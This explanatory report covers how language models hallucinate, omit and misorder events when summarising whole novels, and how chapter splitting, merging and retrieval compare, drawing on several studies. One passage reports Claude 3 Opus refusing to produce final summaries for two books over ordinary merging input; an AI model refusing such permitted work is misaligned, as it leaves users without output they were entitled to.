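# Errors of large language models when given a whole novel at once, and splitting the text as a remedy

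## Novels, context windows and the ways to feed a book to a model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting one small piece at a time. The leading models can take in the full text of a novel in a single prompt, along with an instruction such as "summarise the plot" or "list every scene in which the two sisters quarrel". Readers who know the books and researchers who have tested the models systematically have found that the answers sometimes contain invented details, skip important scenes, or put events in the wrong order. A common remedy is to cut the novel into chapters or shorter pieces and have the model process each one separately. The severity of the errors depends heavily on the model, and models from 2026 do far better than those from 2024, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing which model produced it.

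### Tokens, the context window and attention

Before a model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, which may be single characters, whole short words or fragments of longer ones. Google's guide for programmers, *Understand and count tokens*, puts a token at about four characters and 100 tokens at about 60 to 80 English words. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower range for books, 1.3 to 1.4 tokens per word. Developers cut text in slightly different ways, so the same novel can take up a few per cent more tokens in one model than in another.

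The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Google's *Long context* compares it to short-term memory, which is a fair analogy, but the limit is strict. A chapter outside the window has no influence on the answer unless the model learned about the book in training. The window has to hold the instruction, the novel, any earlier conversation and usually the answer, including the "thinking" text that many recent models generate before they reply.

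A mechanism called attention connects the tokens in the context window. For each token, the model computes weights that set how much each earlier token contributes to the computation, so it can use a name in chapter 2 when it processes a "she" in chapter 40. A longer text divides the weight among more tokens, which is one reason it can lead to worse results.

### How long novels are

*Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on forty works of English-language fiction from Project Gutenberg, a free library of out-of-copyright books. The chapters average 2,845 words, or 3,696 tokens, which is 1.3 tokens per word. Multiplying by the average of 27 chapters per book gives roughly 100,000 tokens for a book. The collection is a slightly odd one to average, because it takes ten works from each of four length bands, from under 32,000 tokens to over 128,000,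 and the shorter bands contain children's books and single volumes of multi-volume Victorian novels. Google gives a similar figure, equating one million tokens with about eight English novels of average length, or 125,000 tokens each.

Windows have grown past that size only recently. According to Google, earlier models had windows of 8,000 tokens, and later ones had 32,000, then 128,000, then a million. Hamilton and colleagues compared these four sizes with the lengths of ten famous novels, from Kafka's *The Metamorphosis* to *War and Peace*. Even *The Metamorphosis*, which many would call a long short story, exceeds 8,000 tokens. Most of the ten exceed 128,000, but all of them fit within a million. A model with a 128,000-token window could therefore take in all of *Heart of Darkness* but not all of *Little Women*.

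*The Count of Monte Cristo* is a good example because it is near the upper end. Fu and colleagues put its length at close to half a million words. A book of 500,000 words would come to between 650,000 and 700,000 tokens, at 1.3 to 1.4 tokens per word. The novel is a little under 500,000 words, and they estimate it at close to 600,000 tokens. That is nearly five times a window of 128,000 tokens and three times a window of 200,000. The book fits in a window of one million, with some 400,000 tokens left for the instruction and the answer. When Fu and colleagues chose models for their experiments, they found only two in wide use that could hold it, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5.

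### The windows of late 2026

A context window of about a million tokens has since become the usual size. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives that figure for all four of the company's current models, including the cheapest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. The Gemini 4 models, which Google released in November 2026, have a combined limit of 1,048,576 tokens for input and output, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The same notes list windows of a million tokens for models from DeepSeek and Meta. Smaller models that people can download and run themselves may have smaller windows. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* page gives up to 256,000 tokens for the Gemma 4 family.

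| Model | Context window in tokens | *The Count of Monte Cristo* (about 600,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | 1,000,000 | fits |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 (input at most 922,000) | fits |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, Neon, Hydrogen | 1,048,576, shared by input and output | fits |
| Gemma 4 | up to 256,000 | does not fit |

These figures apply to programmers who send text to the models directly. Someone who pastes a novel into a chat app may have much less room. According to a Google help page from the time of the Gemini 3.1 models, users of the Gemini app get 32,000 tokens without a subscription, 128,000 on the cheapest paid plan and a million on the two more expensive ones. A window of 32,000 tokens holds fewer than nine chapters of average length. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million tokens for the newest models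 in the Claude app, 500,000 for several slightly older ones and 200,000 for the rest.

Apart from accuracy, price can be a reason to split a novel. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra but doubles the rate for the whole request once the prompt passes 272,000 tokens. Sending *The Count of Monte Cristo* in one piece therefore costs about $12 each time, while sending it in three pieces of 200,000 tokens would cost $6 in all. The same book costs about $2.40 at Anthropic's base price of $4 per million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5.

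### Hallucination, omission and chronology error

The examples below illustrate the three errors with Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* because it is a familiar novel. The faulty summaries are made up.

A hallucination here means a statement or quotation that the text of the novel does not support. Suppose a summary of *Pride and Prejudice* says that Mr Bennet finds Wickham in London, fights a duel with him and comes home wounded. The novel has no duel, but Mrs Bennet worries that there will be one, so someone who read the book years ago could easily believe the summary. Invented dialogue and real actions attributed to the wrong character are also hallucinations.

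An omission is a missing event, character or detail that matters to the story. Suppose a summary of *Pride and Prejudice* reports Lydia's flight with Wickham and their wedding, but not that Darcy tracked the couple down and paid Wickham to marry her. Each sentence is true, but the reader doesn't learn why Wickham married a girl without money, or what Elizabeth finds out about Darcy before she accepts him. Deciding what counts as an omission takes judgement, because any summary leaves out nearly everything. A summary can skip the dishes at a Longbourn dinner, but sensible readers might disagree about whether it can leave out Charlotte Lucas's marriage to Mr Collins.

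In a chronology error, the summary puts an event in the wrong order or at the wrong point in the story. It might send Elizabeth to Pemberley, Darcy's estate, before he first proposes to her in Kent. Both events are in the book, but she angrily refuses his proposal some months before the visit to Pemberley, which helps to change her mind. Novels complicate this by telling some events out of order. Wickham's attempt to elope with Darcy's young sister takes place before the book opens, but Elizabeth learns of it only from Darcy's letter, about halfway through. A summary may reasonably mention it at either point, but it is wrong if it says Elizabeth already knows about the attempt when she first meets Wickham.

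Some of these errors are harder to catch than others. A checker can test a suspected hallucination by looking for a passage that supports it. Catching a chronology error means comparing at least two passages, and each sentence in the summary may be accurate on its own. To notice an omission, the checker has to know the book, because the summary contains nothing to look up. Researchers often report faithfulness, the share of a summary's claims that the book supports. Omissions do not lower this score, so a summary of *Pride and Prejudice* that stopped after Darcy's first proposal could be perfectly faithful.

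### Whole-book input, splitting and retrieval

With whole-book input, the user gives the model the full text of the novel in a single prompt. Fu and colleagues asked for a very detailed plot summary, told the model not to use anything it already knew about the book, and put the entire text after these instructions. Google recommends the opposite order for most long prompts, with the question at the end. Whole-book input leaves nothing out, so no one has to guess beforehand which passages will matter. If a remark in the third chapter explains a death in the fiftieth, the model has both. Whole-book input is therefore the natural choice for global reasoning, meaning reasoning that needs evidence from distant parts of a book.

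Splitting divides the novel into chapters or shorter pieces, and the model processes each in a separate request. To summarise the whole book, some methods merge the partial summaries level by level (hierarchical merging), while others keep a single summary that the model revises after each new piece (incremental updating). Fu and colleagues recount that early models had such small context windows that summarising a book in pieces was the only option. Chapters are convenient pieces because they are short and the author has already chosen the breaks. Hamilton and colleagues point out that the average chapter is about as long as the texts on which developers often do the first and main part of a model's training, around 4,096 tokens. But splitting also removes context. A model that receives only chapter 20 cannot identify "the colonel", or recognise the letter on the table as the one from chapter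 6, unless the request includes that information.

Retrieval means searching the book for passages relevant to a question and giving the model only those. In a typical system, software cuts the novel into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way, then adds the passages with the closest numbers to the prompt. Programmers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It costs little to run, works on a text of any length, and suits a question with a local answer, such as what Darcy's letter says about Wickham. It works much less well for a summary, because a few passages can't cover the whole plot. Evidence of how Elizabeth's opinion of Darcy changes is also spread across dozens of scenes, many of which never state her opinion explicitly. People may be using retrieval without realising it. Anthropic explains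 that "projects" in the Claude app, where users store documents for repeated use, rely on retrieval and load only the relevant content into the window, so the model may not receive every chapter of a novel uploaded to a project.

### Books that do not fit and books that models use badly

When a novel is too long for the context window, part of it never reaches the model. Depending on the product, the software may refuse the request or carry on with less than the whole text. Google warns users of its app that when material exceeds the window, answers may not take all of it into account, or may miss details and connections. The Claude app, with certain settings on, summarises earlier messages as a conversation nears the limit, so a novel pasted in at the start could later be present only in condensed form. If a summary produced this way lacks the final chapters, the reason is simply that the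 whole text did not fit, and a larger window or smaller pieces will fix the problem.

A model can also answer wrongly when the whole novel is in its window. This is now the more important failure, because a window of a million tokens can hold *War and Peace*. Hamilton and colleagues found an example among models released in early 2025. They had each model summarise a novel from its full text and compared the result with summaries the same model had written chapter by chapter, scoring the similarity from 0 to 1. Google's Gemma 3 27b, which has a window of 128,000 tokens, scored 0.72 on books under 32,000 tokens. On books of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, which still fitted, it scored 0.16, lower than the 0.25 for randomly paired summaries. GPT-4.1 scored a steady 0.80 or 0.81 on the same books. Both models had room for the novels, so the size of the window cannot explain the difference.

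Google acknowledges a milder version of the problem in its own guide. Developers often test long context windows by hiding one fact, a "needle", in a large body of text and asking the model to find it. Gemini models find a single needle with about 99 per cent accuracy. With several needles, according to the guide, accuracy is lower and can vary a great deal with the context. A plot summary needs hundreds of facts from throughout the book, in the right order.

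## A report from the makers of a literary analysis tool

A team at Harvard University ran into all three errors while building a program for studying novels. *Story Ribbons* (Yeh, Menon and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models struggle with long inputs, such as an entire story, and that this led to hallucinations, chronology mistakes and omissions of key events. The team gives this as its reason for splitting every text into chapters and numbered lines. The paper makes the claim in a single sentence and is mostly about something else, but the team describes its workaround in detail and tested how well it performed.

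Their program, also called Story Ribbons, draws a novel as a chart. Each character is a coloured ribbon running left to right through the chapters. The ribbon's height shows where the character is, and it gets thicker where the character matters more. In the chart of *Pride and Prejudice*, a reader can follow Elizabeth's ribbon from one house to another and see who else is there. Users can also open a chapter's text next to the chart, ask the model questions, or have it rank the characters by a trait they choose, such as sense of duty. Three literary scholars helped design the program over six months and are co-authors of the paper. Yeh and colleagues presented it in November 2025 at IEEE VIS, a conference on data visualisation.

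To draw the chart, the program needs data on who is present in every scene, where the scene takes place and what happens. Novels lack the labels that provide much of this information in a film script. Errors also matter more than in a plot summary, because a missing scene leaves a gap in a character's ribbon, and a misplaced one shows the character in the wrong location.

### From chapters to scenes to summaries

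Yeh and colleagues' pipeline begins by splitting the novel into chapters, the only step that requires human help. They first tried to have a model find the chapter markers ("Chapter I" and so on), but it often missed chapters or got the punctuation wrong. This surprised them, because finding chapter headings does not seem hard. They suggest that the length of the input may be the cause, since this step needs more text in the context window than any other.

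Software then splits each chapter into numbered lines. Yeh and colleagues say only that the numbers help with processing the text, but they probably help because a model can mark a scene by its first and last line numbers, such as 41 and 96, and ordinary software can fetch those lines from the original. Without the numbers, the model would have to copy out the scene's opening words to mark where it begins, and it might copy them wrongly. The numbers also make it easy to keep the scenes in order. A model can still give the wrong number, however.

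Next, a model divides each chapter into scenes. For this and most other steps, the team used GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model from OpenAI. At first the results varied between runs. One of the literary scholars pointed out that there may be no right answer, because much of the language of scenes comes from plays and films. The team settled on a rule that a new scene starts when the place changes, and told the model to explain why it started each one. This made the results somewhat more consistent.

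For each scene, the model writes a summary, names the place and lists the characters. It rates the scene's conflict and importance from 0 to 1 and its mood from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). It also describes how each character feels and picks a quotation as evidence.

The model sometimes made up or altered quoted dialogue, for instance by turning a third-person sentence into the first person. The software therefore searches the text for every quotation. If it doesn't find an exact match, it discards the quotation and shows a short explanation of the character's emotions instead. This check takes almost no computation and does not rely on a model's judgement, but it is crude. It rejects a quotation with one changed comma and accepts a real line of Elizabeth's even if the model has credited it to Jane.

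GPT-4o mini also often failed to recognise that "Jane", "Jane Bennet" and "Miss Bennet" were the same person. The team used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to group such duplicates, which it had done better in early trials. Claude also grouped duplicate names for places.

The pipeline uses the scene records to summarize each chapter, including how each pair of characters interacted, and to summarize the characters and places. This resembles hierarchical merging, except that it produces a structured file instead of a single summary of the book. Several steps run in parallel, so the whole process takes only 3.9 minutes for *Little Women*.

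### How well the pipeline worked

Yeh and colleagues ran the pipeline on 36 works. Thirty came from Project Gutenberg: 21 novels, five plays, two poems and two works of non-fiction. GPT-4o mini wrote the other six, which were therefore unlikely to have been in any model's training data.

The share of quotations that really occurred in the text depended on the kind of work and on what the quotation was for.

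| Quotations | Share that were real |
|---|---|
| From plays | 0.97 |
| From stories written by GPT-4o mini | 0.90 |
| From novels, poems and non-fiction | 0.85 |
| Chosen to illustrate a theme | 0.94 |
| Chosen to illustrate a character | 0.79 |

These figures describe the model's output before the software discarded quotations that didn't exactly match the text. Outside the plays and the machine-written stories, about one quotation in seven was invented or altered. Among quotations about characters, it was one in five. The model was working on one chapter at a time, so splitting had not stopped it from hallucinating quotations. The exact-match check removed them afterwards, and it would work just as well on quotations from a whole-book prompt. The figures probably overstate outright invention, because small copying errors also count as failures.

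The team checked the pipeline for omissions and chronology errors against study guides from SparkNotes and LitCharts. They used one chapter or act from the start, middle and end of each of six works: *The Great Gatsby*, *Alice in Wonderland*, *Romeo and Juliet*, *The Odyssey*, *Pygmalion* and *Don Quixote*. The pipeline picked up 90.4 per cent of the events in the SparkNotes summaries and 90.1 per cent of those in LitCharts, and made no mistakes in chronology. This was close to the overlap between the two human-written guides, which was 93.6 per cent. The results were about as good for the middle and end of a work as for the beginning.

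This is a good result on a small and favourable sample. It covers 18 chapters or acts, all from works so famous that GPT-4o mini was very probably trained on them, perhaps along with the study guides. The team had little choice about this, because they classed a work as well known if both publishers had a guide to it, so the eight lesser-known works had no pair of guides to compare with. They compared the two groups in other ways and found no significant difference in performance.

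The perfect score for chronology comes from comparing events only within a single chapter or act. The software had the order of the chapters from the start, so splitting prevents a model from swapping events that fall in different chapters. It doesn't help with events that a novel tells out of order, such as Wickham's attempt to elope with Darcy's sister.

Yeh and colleagues also found no significant difference in performance between long and short works. One would expect this when the model handles a chapter at a time, because a longer book mostly means more requests, not longer ones. The result shows that the pipeline can handle long books, but not whether a model could handle one in a single prompt. A comparison of long and short chapters would have been more informative. The chapters of *Ulysses* average about 1,400 lines, four fifths the length of the whole of *The Metamorphosis*, but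 the team do not break down their results by chapter length.

### An observation without a comparison

The paper does not report any test in which the team gave a model a whole novel and counted its errors. It also does not give the books, the prompts or the number of attempts behind the remark about analysing an entire story at once. The remark comes from people who had spent months on the problem, and there is no reason to doubt that they saw what they describe. But it provides no error rate and cannot show how much of the improvement came from splitting the text.

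Unlike a simple whole-book prompt, the finished pipeline also includes a definition of a scene, a request for reasons, a search for every quotation and a separate model for duplicate names. Any of these could have reduced the errors without splitting. To isolate the effect of splitting, one would have to give the same model the same book and task, and change only whether the text arrived whole or in pieces. A later section describes experiments of this kind by other researchers.

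The longest works may also have been too long for the model's context window, which is 128,000 tokens according to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024). *Ulysses* has about 265,000 words, or some 345,000 to 370,000 tokens, so it is nearly three times too long. The team's own line count supports this, since their copy of *Ulysses* has 25,435 lines and would fit only if the lines averaged no more than five tokens, or about four words. *War and Peace* is roughly twice as long as *Ulysses*. Yeh and colleagues call *Ulysses* the longest text in their collection even though *War and Peace* is on the list, so they may have processed only part of Tolstoy's novel.

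Shorter works such as *The Metamorphosis* and *The Great Gatsby* would have fit easily. The average work in the collection has 8,846 lines. If its lines are as long as those of *Ulysses*, it comes to between 120,000 and 130,000 tokens, which is right at the limit even before counting the prompt and the answer. GPT-4o mini could at best have received a shortened text of a much longer book, so missing events would be unsurprising.

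The limit on answer length is another possible cause of omissions. GPT-4o mini can produce at most about 16,000 tokens per request. For *Ulysses*, the pipeline recorded 190 scenes, 271 characters and 583 quotations. A single answer would have about 84 tokens for each scene, to cover the summary, place, ratings, characters, emotions and quotations. Even a model that handled long inputs perfectly would have to leave most of this out. Splitting the novel solves the problem because each chapter gets its own answer.

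So the failures that Yeh and colleagues saw could have occurred because the text did not fit in the context window, because there was no room left for the answer, or because the model made poor use of a text it had in full. Only the last of these would show that whole-book input itself reduces accuracy. If the main problem was size, the larger windows of late 2026 have largely removed it.

### The two works cited in support

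Yeh and colleagues cite two sources for their claim. One concerns Clover Connections, a chart of a novel's characters for book clubs, which Natalie House and Andrew Johnston developed at the University of Technology Sydney. House's doctoral thesis, *Character-Centric Literary Visualisation for Casual Discussion and Analysis* (2024), describes the work in more detail. House began with *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* and *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. House pasted the full text of one chapter into ChatGPT, named a character and asked for that character's goals, actions and motivations.

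ChatGPT sometimes assigned a trait to the wrong character or gave one that did not suit the story, and House concluded that someone familiar with the book has to check the output. This is good evidence that models make mistakes about novels, but each prompt contained only a single chapter, so whole-book input cannot have caused these mistakes. House worked with chapters for a literary reason, since a literary scholar whom House consulted said that time in a novel stretches around important moments and that a summary divided by chapter follows this best.

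The other reference is to a much larger study, *FABLES* (2024), in which Kim, Chang and colleagues paid people who had read recently published books to judge summaries of them by five models. The readers criticised summaries from all five for factual mistakes, muddled chronology and missing information, the three errors that Yeh and colleagues list. However, every summary was produced by hierarchical merging. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Mixtral received the books in pieces of only 2,048 tokens. The pieces were 100,000 tokens for GPT-4 Turbo and 180,000 for Claude 3 Opus, enough in the latter case to hold most of the books whole.

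The chronology results are the opposite of what one would expect if long inputs were the main cause of chronology errors. Readers complained about chronology in 33 per cent of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus and 36 per cent of those by GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 46 to 62 per cent for the models that worked from small pieces. This does not show that larger pieces are better, because Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo were also newer and more capable than most of the others. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo make a closer comparison, but they are still different models, and the gap between them is only ten percentage points on 26 books.

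Omissions show no clear relation to the size of the pieces. Readers noted them in 52 per cent of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus and 81 per cent of those by GPT-4 Turbo, while the models given small pieces ranged from 65 to 85 per cent. One finding fits what Yeh and colleagues say. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo tended to give too much space to the ending of a book and too little to the beginning, and Kim and colleagues suspected that the models had difficulty with long inputs. But this is a problem of emphasis, and it is far from sufficient evidence that whole-book input produces all three errors and that splitting the text cures them.

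### Errors that remained after splitting

Splitting the text created some problems and left others unsolved. For example, GPT-4o mini was told to start a new scene when the place changed. The team checked 3,796 scene breaks and found that 72.7 per cent followed the rule. In most of the other cases, the model started a new scene because a character came or went, or because the focus of the text shifted. The length of the novel cannot explain these errors, since the model had only a chapter to process and a clear rule to follow.

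Yeh and colleagues found more problems when they asked 16 people with a strong interest in literature to try the program. Each spent about half an hour exploring a work they already knew and could therefore spot mistakes. A reader of *The Odyssey* noticed that Polyphemus and Cyclops appeared as two characters, although Polyphemus is the name of the Cyclops whom Odysseus blinds. A reader of *The Metamorphosis* found an entry for Gregor's parents as well as entries for Mr and Mrs Samsa.

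The step that groups duplicate names should have caught both mistakes. Yeh and colleagues explain that this task requires context from the scene or the entire story, and that the model struggled with it. Splitting can make the task harder by separating the passages that connect two names, but it is not obviously the cause here. Book 9 of *The Odyssey* uses both names for the same giant, so a single piece contained the evidence.

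House, who checked and merged the names by hand, describes a case in which one chapter is not enough to identify a character. Draco Malfoy first appears in *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* only as a pale boy and is named in a later chapter. A model given just the earlier chapter can identify him only from memorised knowledge.

Half of the 16 participants said that the model did not offer deeper literary insights. One asked what to take away from *Alice in Wonderland* and got answers such as the absurdity of authority. Two wanted analysis that drew the book together and was less "bounded by chapters". The program's design may have contributed to this. When a user asks a general question, the model receives only the question and the data that the pipeline has extracted, not the novel. If a detail was left out of that data because it seemed unimportant when the model processed chapter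 3, the model cannot find it later, even if the user's question makes it important. For questions about a particular scene or chapter, the program does supply the text.

Themes had a similar problem. The study guides usually name three to five themes for a work, while the pipeline often found more than 30, and for *Ulysses* it found 274. For *Jane Eyre*, one reader saw separate entries for the beauty and the harshness of nature but none for feminism, which the reader considered a core theme of the book. A theme like that builds up over the whole novel, so a model that processes one scene at a time may never have enough text to identify it. This explanation is plausible, but nobody checked whether GPT-4o mini would have identified feminism if given more of the novel.

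The same doubt applies to the ratings of importance. The participant who read *The Metamorphosis* was surprised that Gregor's sister Grete ranked near the bottom in many scenes, because her betrayal of him is central to the story. The participant thought the low ranking might reflect how seldom she appears. Another possible explanation is that a model given a scene without the book's ending has little basis for ranking her highly, though Kafka's story is famous enough that the ending may have been in its training data anyway.

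Fourteen of the 16 participants said the program's unexpected behaviour did not affect their trust in the charts. But they had all chosen works they knew, and several said the program made most sense for books the user had already read. One participant and one of the literary scholars worried that people who had not read the book would accept the model's account of it without checking.

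## Readers checking summaries of books they have read

Paying people to read whole novels so that they can check summaries is slow and expensive. Famous novels that many people have already read make a poor test, because models have usually learned about them in training. Kim and colleagues avoided both problems in early 2024 by hiring people who had recently read new books for pleasure. Newer models have replaced the five in their study, so its percentages are out of date, but it shows in unusual detail how summaries of novels go wrong.

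### How the readers judged the summaries

Kim and colleagues recruited 14 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork and bought electronic copies of 26 books they had read. Nearly all the books came out in 2023 or early 2024, so the models were probably not trained on them. Most are romances, fantasies or thrillers, and one, David Grann's *The Wager*, is non-fiction. The books average 121,000 tokens.

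Each of the five models summarised each book, in about 600 tokens on average. GPT-4 then broke the 130 summaries into 3,158 single claims, each understandable on its own. One claim about the fantasy romance *Divine Rivals* was that the heroine's brother is involved in a war between two gods. The reader, who had the full text and a search function, labelled each claim faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. The reader also gave a reason for each label, quoted evidence from the book where possible, and commented on each summary as a whole. The findings on omissions, chronology and emphasis come from these overall comments.

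For each book, one reader judged all five summaries, which took about 11 hours and paid $200. For two of the books, a second reader judged 115 of the same claims and agreed with the first on 91 per cent. Two readers would often agree by chance, because most claims were true. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable, but a gap of a few percentage points between two models is not reliable evidence that one is better.

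### How many claims were wrong, and why they were hard to check

| Model | Size of pieces in tokens | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Impossible to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% | 7% | 2% | under 1% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78% | 16% | 5% | 1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78% | 12% | 8% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72% | 13% | 11% | 4% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 69% | 17% | 11% | 3% |

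At these rates, a typical summary by Claude 3 Opus contained about two claims that the book did not fully support, and one by Mixtral contained eight or nine. Readers found every claim faithful in only four of the 130 summaries. None of the four was by Claude 3 Opus, even though it was the best model overall.

Kim and colleagues sorted 205 of the unfaithful claims by subject. The largest group, 39 per cent, misdescribed a character's situation or a relationship. Another 32 per cent concerned events, such as an invented confrontation in *Yellowface* between the narrator and a dead writer's mother. The rest were about causes and motives, characters' thoughts, or the book as a whole, including its themes and structure.

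Readers could refute 37 per cent of these claims with a single passage. For example, one summary of *The Guest* placed a party at Victor's house, but in the book it is at Helen's. Half of the claims required indirect reasoning. One was that Alex and Jack, two characters in *The Guest*, bond over their shared experiences. No sentence in the novel contradicts this, but the reader rejected it because Jack comes from a rich, sheltered home and Alex plainly does not live like that. A claim that the heroine of *The Spy Coast* is a skilled assassin is even harder to check by searching, because the objection is that nothing in the book supports it.

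### Omissions, order and endings

Kim and colleagues divided the omissions readers reported into five kinds. For each kind, the table gives the share of each model's summaries in which a reader noted at least one such omission.

| Missing | Example | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Alex nearly drowns early in *The Guest* | 33% | 58% | 38% | 65% | 38% |
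| Details | Carver and Roman are the same person in *Divine Rivals* | 17% | 38% | 35% | 35% | 38% |
| Themes | Water, pools and beaches as recurring metaphors | 13% | 15% | 4% | 15% | 19% |
| Relationships | Clover and the Desert King are mates in *Viciously Yours* | 8% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| Characters | The main antagonists of *She Is a Haunting* | 4% | 23% | 8% | 8% | 23% |

The true rates are probably higher, because readers did not list everything that was missing. Some of these omissions may be due to lack of space, since a summary of 600 tokens is about a two-hundredth of the length of the book. But lack of space doesn't explain leaving out that Carver and Roman are the same person, which takes half a sentence to say and is central to the love story. Some models also filled space with vague or generic statements, which readers found in 38 per cent of the summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo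 and Mixtral. *BooookScore* (2023), an earlier study of how coherent book summaries are, also found that omissions were the most common error under both hierarchical merging and incremental updating.

Some of the remarks about chronology describe clear mistakes. A summary of *You, Again* put a marriage proposal before events that precede it in the book. Other remarks are matters of taste. *Weyward* alternates between the stories of three women, while GPT-4 Turbo's summary told them one after another. The reader pointed this out but still called the summary good.

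The complaint that summaries give endings too much weight rests on few cases. It applied to at least 20 per cent of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus (about five) and 8 per cent of those by GPT-4 Turbo (about two). One reader complained that Claude's summary of *Divine Rivals* dwelt on the last couple of chapters, but it was also the only summary the reader had seen so far that covered the final chapter.

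### Errors in spite of splitting, and because of it

All these errors arose under hierarchical merging. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Mixtral never received much more than half an average chapter's worth of text at once, yet between 22 and 31 per cent of their claims were not rated faithful, and their summaries lacked key events. Splitting a novel therefore does not get rid of hallucinations or omissions.

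The other two models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, often had the entire book, as Kim and colleagues note. Going by their token counts, 25 of the 26 books would fit into a single piece for Claude 3 Opus, and five would for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3 Opus, which came closest to whole-book input, was also the most faithful, though it was the strongest of the five models anyway. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo tied at 78 per cent, although GPT-4 Turbo's pieces were almost fifty times as long. No model summarised the same book both whole and in pieces, so the study cannot show that whole-book input causes errors either.

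Splitting seems to have caused some hallucinations. The software cut the books by length, so the last piece sometimes held only an author biography or similar material. GPT-4 Turbo's summary of *Six Scorched Roses*, a fantasy romance, adds a second plot about modern city-dwellers, including an aspiring Instagram influencer and a TikTok creator. The book has no such characters, but its last pages mention the author's social media accounts. Material from the front or back of the book affected 19 to 35 per cent of each model's summaries, except those by Claude 3 Opus. Claude refused to produce a final summary for two books, in one case because it had been asked to merge a plot summary with a description of a table of contents. Removing such pages beforehand would avoid the problem.

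Merging is another source of error. In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) repeated the merging steps for 22 of the same books with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, this time keeping every intermediate summary. They used a program to trace unsupported claims back to the step where they first appeared. Of the traced claims, 20 per cent first appeared when the model summarised pieces of the novel, 47 per cent in the first round of merging and 32 per cent in the last. These figures cover only the errors that the program caught and could trace, about 24 in an average run, but the pattern is plausible because a model that merges summaries no longer has the novel and may guess when it has to connect two events.

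If that is the reason, giving the model some of the original text while it merges should help. Ou and Lapata (2025) tried this in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and checked summaries of one novel by hand. With ordinary merging, 59 per cent of the claims were correct. With a single prompt containing the novel, cut short if it exceeded the 128,000-token window, 60 per cent were correct. Merging with key sentences from the novel alongside the summaries raised the figure to 73 per cent. This is encouraging, but if the summaries had about 24 claims each, as Kim and colleagues' did, the improvement is about three claims per summary.

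### Models as checkers

Kim and colleagues also tested whether models could check the claims in place of readers. They used 723 claims about seven of the shorter books, of which readers had labelled 69 unfaithful and 654 faithful. Claude 3 Opus did best. Given the whole book and one claim at a time, it caught 41 of the unfaithful claims and wrongly rejected 31 of the faithful ones. GPT-4 Turbo caught 28 and wrongly rejected 48. Three quarters of the unfaithful claims that Claude 3 Opus missed required indirect reasoning. Claude 3 Opus cost about $1.50 per claim, only slightly less than the readers, who cost about $1.65.

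In this test, GPT-4 Turbo did even worse than with the whole book when it received only five short passages found by keyword search, or only the quotations that readers had chosen as evidence. Many of those quotations made little sense out of context.

A year later, Metropolitansky and Larson got the opposite result with different models and a search that retrieved more text. It supplied the 15 pieces of the novel closest in meaning to the claim, up to a quarter of an average book. They also tested VeriTrail, their tracing program, which checks a claim against the summaries it came from and then works back towards the novel.

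| Checker | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini with the whole book | 18% | 1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the whole book | 31% | 10% |
| GPT-4o with 15 retrieved pieces | 70% | 17% |
| VeriTrail with GPT-4o | 71% | 4% |

GPT-4.1 Mini accepted almost everything, which makes it nearly useless for finding errors. The comparison does not isolate the effect of length, because GPT-4o was not among the models that received the whole book. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. The researchers had GPT-4o check sentences about recent novels and compared its verdicts with those of three trained judges. With the full text, an existing checking method based on GPT-4o was right 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Their own version,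 which gave GPT-4o only the relevant passage of about 4,000 tokens, was right 92 per cent of the time. However, they already knew which passage was relevant, because they had written each question about a particular one. Someone who checks an ordinary summary has to find the passage first.

Human checkers can also be unreliable. When Deng and colleagues gave the same passages to paid crowd workers, the majority verdict was right only 68 per cent of the time. Deng and colleagues also argue that readers who judge from memory, as in Kim and colleagues' study, can check a book only superficially. This concern is fair for small details, though Kim's readers could search the text.

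### Human checks since 2024

Error rates from later studies are hard to compare with the original ones because they depend heavily on how the claims are extracted and labelled. Metropolitansky and Larson labelled 734 claims from new summaries and found that the books did not fully support 12 per cent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's and 14 per cent of GPT-4's. In Kim and colleagues' study, readers had judged 28 and 22 per cent of the same models' claims less than faithful. Metropolitansky and Larson used a different program to extract the claims, did the labelling themselves, and accepted nearly half of the claims because these repeated information that the earlier readers had confirmed.

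Deng and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 16 novels, most of them published after January 2025. The models answered questions about particular passages with the entire book in the prompt. Between 45 and 64 per cent of the sentences in their answers passed the automatic check. This looks much worse than the 2024 summaries, but the questions were more detailed, and one wrong fact failed a whole sentence. The check could also reject a true sentence if its support was in another chapter.

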